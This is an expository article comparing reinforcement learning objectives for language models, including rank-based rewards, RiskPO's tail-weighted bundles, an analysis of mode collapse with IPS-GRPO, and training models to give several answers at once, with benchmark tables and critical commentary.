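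Ranking also allows different goals to apply to different answers. In another experiment, the 7B model had to give answers that were both correct and short. The GRPO version subtracted 0.2 times the relative length from every score. The ranked version rewarded correctness in the best two of four answers, and subtracted 0.4 times the relative length only for the two longest. With the penalty, GRPO's pass@1 fell to 15.7%, below the base model's 22.4%, while the ranked version kept a pass@1 of 40.3% and eliminated extremely long responses. Parmas and colleagues attribute GRPO's drop to interference from the length penalty, which can reward a useless short answer. They report only one penalty strength, so a weaker one might have worked with GRPO.

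None of these language model experiments uses the median. Parmas and colleagues test it only on a small regression problem, fitting a line to points generated by y = 2x − 1 plus noise. They replaced 12% of the training labels with values from a different line. The reward for each point was minus the squared error. Over ten repetitions, training on the mean gave a mean squared error of 1.1 on clean data, while training on the median gave 0.064, close to the 0.0625 caused by the noise alone. The median works well here because the extreme errors come from bad labels and should be ignored, but when a language model's scores are reliable, the extreme ones may be the ones that matter.

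In a simulated investment task, one asset has a high normal return but crashes with probability 0.1 per episode in training and 0.35 in testing. The policy trained on the mean log of final wealth put 70% of the money in this asset, while the policy trained on the lower ranks (the worst fifth of outcomes) put 16% there. The first policy earned 14.6% on average but lost money in 35% of test runs, while the second earned 10.7% and lost money in 0.5%.

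### RiskPO and the worst bundles

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, also want a model to solve harder problems, but they emphasise low scores instead of high ones. They argue that optimising the mean focuses training too much on questions the model already answers well. Their objective, Mixed Value-at-Risk, gives extra weight to scores below the 0.2 quantile, ordinary weight to those between the 0.2 and 0.8 quantiles, and none to those above.

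One right-or-wrong score has no useful tail, so they combine questions into bundles. With five questions and several answers to each, the algorithm shuffles the answers and forms bundles with one answer per question. A bundle scores between 0 and 5, and all the answers in it get the same advantage. The algorithm keeps running estimates of the two quantiles, a and b. With extra weight ω on the lower tail, the advantage of a bundle with score R is

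- 0 if R is at least b,
- R − b if R is between a and b,
- (a − b) − (1 + ω)(a − R) if R is below a.

For example, with a = 2, b = 4 and ω = 1, bundles that score 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 have advantages of 0, 0, −1, −2, −4 and −6. An extra right answer raises the advantage most in the worst bundles and not at all in the best ones.

As Ren and colleagues say, bundling avoids the zero advantages that GRPO produces when all the answers to a question are wrong, but the new signal contains little information about the hard question. Its wrong answers have different advantages only because the shuffle put them with different answers to the other four questions. The update can make all of them less likely, but the advantages don't depend on which one was closest to being right.

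They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared it with models trained with GRPO and with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.0 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 79.2 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
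| DAPO | 30.0 | 26.6 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| RiskPO | 33.3 | 33.3 | 60.8 | 81.8 | 29.5 | 41.2 | 46.7 |

RiskPO came first on all six benchmarks, but its largest gains were on AIME, which has only 30 problems each year. Its lead over DAPO there amounts to one problem in 2025 and two in 2024. Excluding AIME reduces its average lead over DAPO from 2.8 points to 1.7. On easier mathematics, coding and geometry benchmarks, RiskPO was between 0 and 1 point ahead of DAPO. Its lead over GRPO on AMC and MATH500 grew as the number of attempts increased to 16.

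These results depend on the bundles. On two easier benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, the average was 68.25% with bundles of five, but without bundling it fell to 65.8%, below GRPO's 66.55%. Separating the effect of bundling from that of the tail weights would require training on the mean score of the same bundles. When Ren and colleagues reversed the weights to favour the best bundles, accuracy on MATH rose only from 52% to 54%, compared with 56% for the cautious version, and the model's answers quickly became less varied.

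Ren and colleagues explain the loss of variety by the covariance between an answer's advantage and its log-probability. In a simplified model, a small update changes the entropy of the answers by roughly minus the step size times this covariance, so raising the probability of answers that are already probable reduces variety. They prove that their objective has a lower covariance than the mean if the model is especially confident both on questions it reliably gets right and on those it reliably gets wrong. They found this pattern in their starting model, though training could change it.

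Parmas and colleagues gain variety by favouring high scores among answers to the same prompt, while Ren and colleagues gain it by favouring low-scoring bundles of different prompts. These methods can have similar effects, as an example with two prompts shows. A model that solves each prompt half the time has the same mean score, 0.5, as a model that always solves one and never the other. But the first model's average best-of-four score is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for the second, so rewarding high scores within a prompt favours the model that doesn't always fail on one of the prompts. Both methods shift training towards prompts with a low success rate, and neither paper tests the median of a language model's scores.

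### Does maximising the mean cause collapse?

A loss of variety matters most when a prompt has several good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training on the mean inevitably concentrates on a few of them, and that more exploration only delays this. They consider a model that picks one of several outcomes with probabilities pᵢ and receives a fixed reward rᵢ. Each pᵢ is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number, the outcome's logit. If the logits follow the exact gradient of the mean reward r̄, then

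d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄).

The factor pᵢ appears because the model samples outcome i, and so updates on it, with probability pᵢ. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the larger upward update and becomes even more common.

The equation is correct, but it doesn't support Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse occurs even when rewards are equal. If all the rewards are equal, every rᵢ − r̄ is zero, so the probabilities don't change. Random sampling could still cause drift in a method without a baseline, but GRPO's advantages are all zero when every answer in the group has the same score.

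If two best answers tie and worse ones remain, the probabilities of the best two drift apart, but ever more slowly. Both have the same advantage, which is the gap between the best reward and the mean, and it shrinks as the worse answers disappear. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, and the others are split 55 to 45 between two equally good ones. By the time the split reaches 90 to 10 under the equation, wrong answers have become about 4,000 times rarer. The drift has no limit in theory, but a training run may end long before it matters.

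If one answer is strictly the best, the exact gradient eventually puts almost all the probability on it. The mean reward is highest when that answer has all the probability, so a designer who wants other answers too has chosen the wrong objective. The starting probabilities, which Sinha and colleagues say determine which answer ends up most probable, can keep a common second-best answer ahead for a long time, but that answer's advantage turns negative once the mean reward exceeds its own reward.

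The result also depends on the optimiser. The paper's abstract says that the log-ratio of two probabilities changes linearly in their reward difference, which doesn't follow from the equation above. It is true of the natural gradient, a method that corrects for how strongly each logit affects the distribution. There the factor pᵢ cancels, and

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ,

so tied answers keep their ratio for ever.

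Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The objective is then the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence, the relative entropy of the new distribution compared with the reference distribution π. This replaces rᵢ in the equation by rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/πᵢ), which falls as pᵢ rises, so popularity no longer feeds on itself without limit. The best distribution has

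pᵢ proportional to πᵢ · exp(rᵢ/β).

With a KL penalty, equally good answers keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, including any imbalance. A small β still allows strong concentration. With β = 0.1, the probability of an answer with reward 1 is multiplied by 2.7 relative to one with reward 0.9, and by about 22,000 relative to one with reward 0. An entropy bonus gives the same objective with a uniform reference model, so it makes equally good answers equally likely. Collapse is not inevitable if the penalty is part of the objective and β stays fixed, although Sinha and colleagues say it is inevitable whatever the regularisation.

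One experiment shows how the result of training can differ from an objective's optimum. An agent on a grid can reach outcome A by 35 paths and outcome B by 7, and the two outcomes have equal rewards. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up at A almost every time. A bonus on the entropy of whole paths would make all 42 paths equally likely at its optimum, so the agent would still reach B 17% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO can lose a good outcome in practice, but the cause is more likely to be sampling and the details of the updates than the objective's optimum.

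### Dividing the reward by its frequency

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability and treat that probability as a constant in the gradient. Each logit then changes at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ · (the sum of all rewards),

which is zero when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. They prove that the probabilities converge to this distribution if the rewards are non-negative and not all zero. The same updates follow from maximising Σ rᵢ log pᵢ. This sum is not the mean of any fixed score, because an outcome's contribution depends on how often it occurs.

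Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates each outcome's probability as its share of the group. Suppose five of eight answers give a right solution A, one gives another right solution B, and two are wrong. Dividing the rewards by these shares gives 1.6 for A and 8 for B, and the group's mean reward is 2. Before GRPO's usual scaling, the advantages are −0.4 for A, 6 for B and −2 for a wrong answer. The update therefore discourages A, even though it is right, because it is common. To avoid huge weights on rare answers, the algorithm never divides by less than a minimum share.

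Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known list of valid solutions. They took the same number of samples for each method and measured how many of these solutions the trained model found. FlowRL is an earlier method that is also designed to make probabilities proportional to reward.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
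|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large on average over five training runs, but they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, IPS-GRPO found 43.9% of the solutions with groups of 16 and a minimum share of 0.2, but 25.6% with groups of 32 and the same minimum, and 17.6% with groups of 4.

In a search for drug molecules, IPS-GRPO also found more distinct candidates than the established method REINVENT. In one task, it found 1,580 above a high threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT. The two methods differ in their whole learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by frequency.

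The method suits right-or-wrong rewards, because wrong answers get no probability and right ones share it equally. With graded rewards, many mediocre answers can together take most of the probability from a good one. If one answer is worth 1 and a hundred others are worth 0.1 each, the best answer gets 9% of the probability and the mean reward is 0.18. The designer also has to decide when two responses count as the same outcome. Sinha and colleagues note that the frequencies are hard to estimate when there are very many outcomes.

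Changing the statistic alone can't solve this problem. The mean, the median and the best of k depend only on the scores, so a model that always gives the same right answer does as well on each of them as one that alternates between two right answers. Training on the best of k may keep more variety because of how it distributes training effort, but an objective that rewards variety for its own sake has to depend on the answers as well as their scores.

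### Training for several answers at once

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mean as the statistic but changes what counts as a run. The model reasons once and then gives K different answers in a single response. The reward is the number of correct answers, plus a format reward that discourages repeats. If only one answer can be correct, that number is 1 when the set contains it and 0 otherwise, which is a form of pass@K.

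This differs from training on the best of K separate samples, because the model can coordinate its answers. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit three diseases with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model trained to maximise the mean reward of a single answer always names the most likely disease and is right half the time. If the model draws two samples independently, its best policy is to name the three diseases with probabilities of about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03. At least one sample is then right only 61% of the time, because both samples often name the same disease. A model that gives two different answers in one response names the two most likely diseases, and one of them is right 80% of the time.

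Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the answers are possible diagnoses, and several can count as right. HotPotQA is a set of factual questions, used here with some of the relevant text removed. MBPP consists of short programming problems. The table compares the new method with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. "Right answers" is the paper's coverage score, and "first answer" is the accuracy of a single answer.

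| Task | Training | Right answers | First answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotPotQA | One answer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| HotPotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| MBPP | Three answers | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

Models trained to give three answers found more right ones in every task and used about half as much text or less, because separate samples repeat much of the same reasoning. On DDXPlus, their first answer became less accurate. Part of the gain comes from the format alone, since a model trained for one answer but prompted for three reached 0.67 on DDXPlus and 0.23 on HotPotQA. Among 30 diagnoses per patient, the model trained for three answers gave about eight different ones, compared with four for the model trained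 for one.

A second version of the method also asks the model for its confidence in each answer. It subtracts from the reward the average squared difference between that confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On DDXPlus, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy for whole sets from 0.13 to 0.02. On HotPotQA, the gap fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to one, although the set contained the right answer less than 30% of the time.

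Puri and colleagues include no mathematics benchmark, so their results can't be compared directly with those for OrderGrad or RiskPO. Their measure of variety on MBPP is also generous, because it counts two programs as different whenever their syntax differs. In the paper's example, the model writes three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, but one stores the lengths in variables and the other stores the text.
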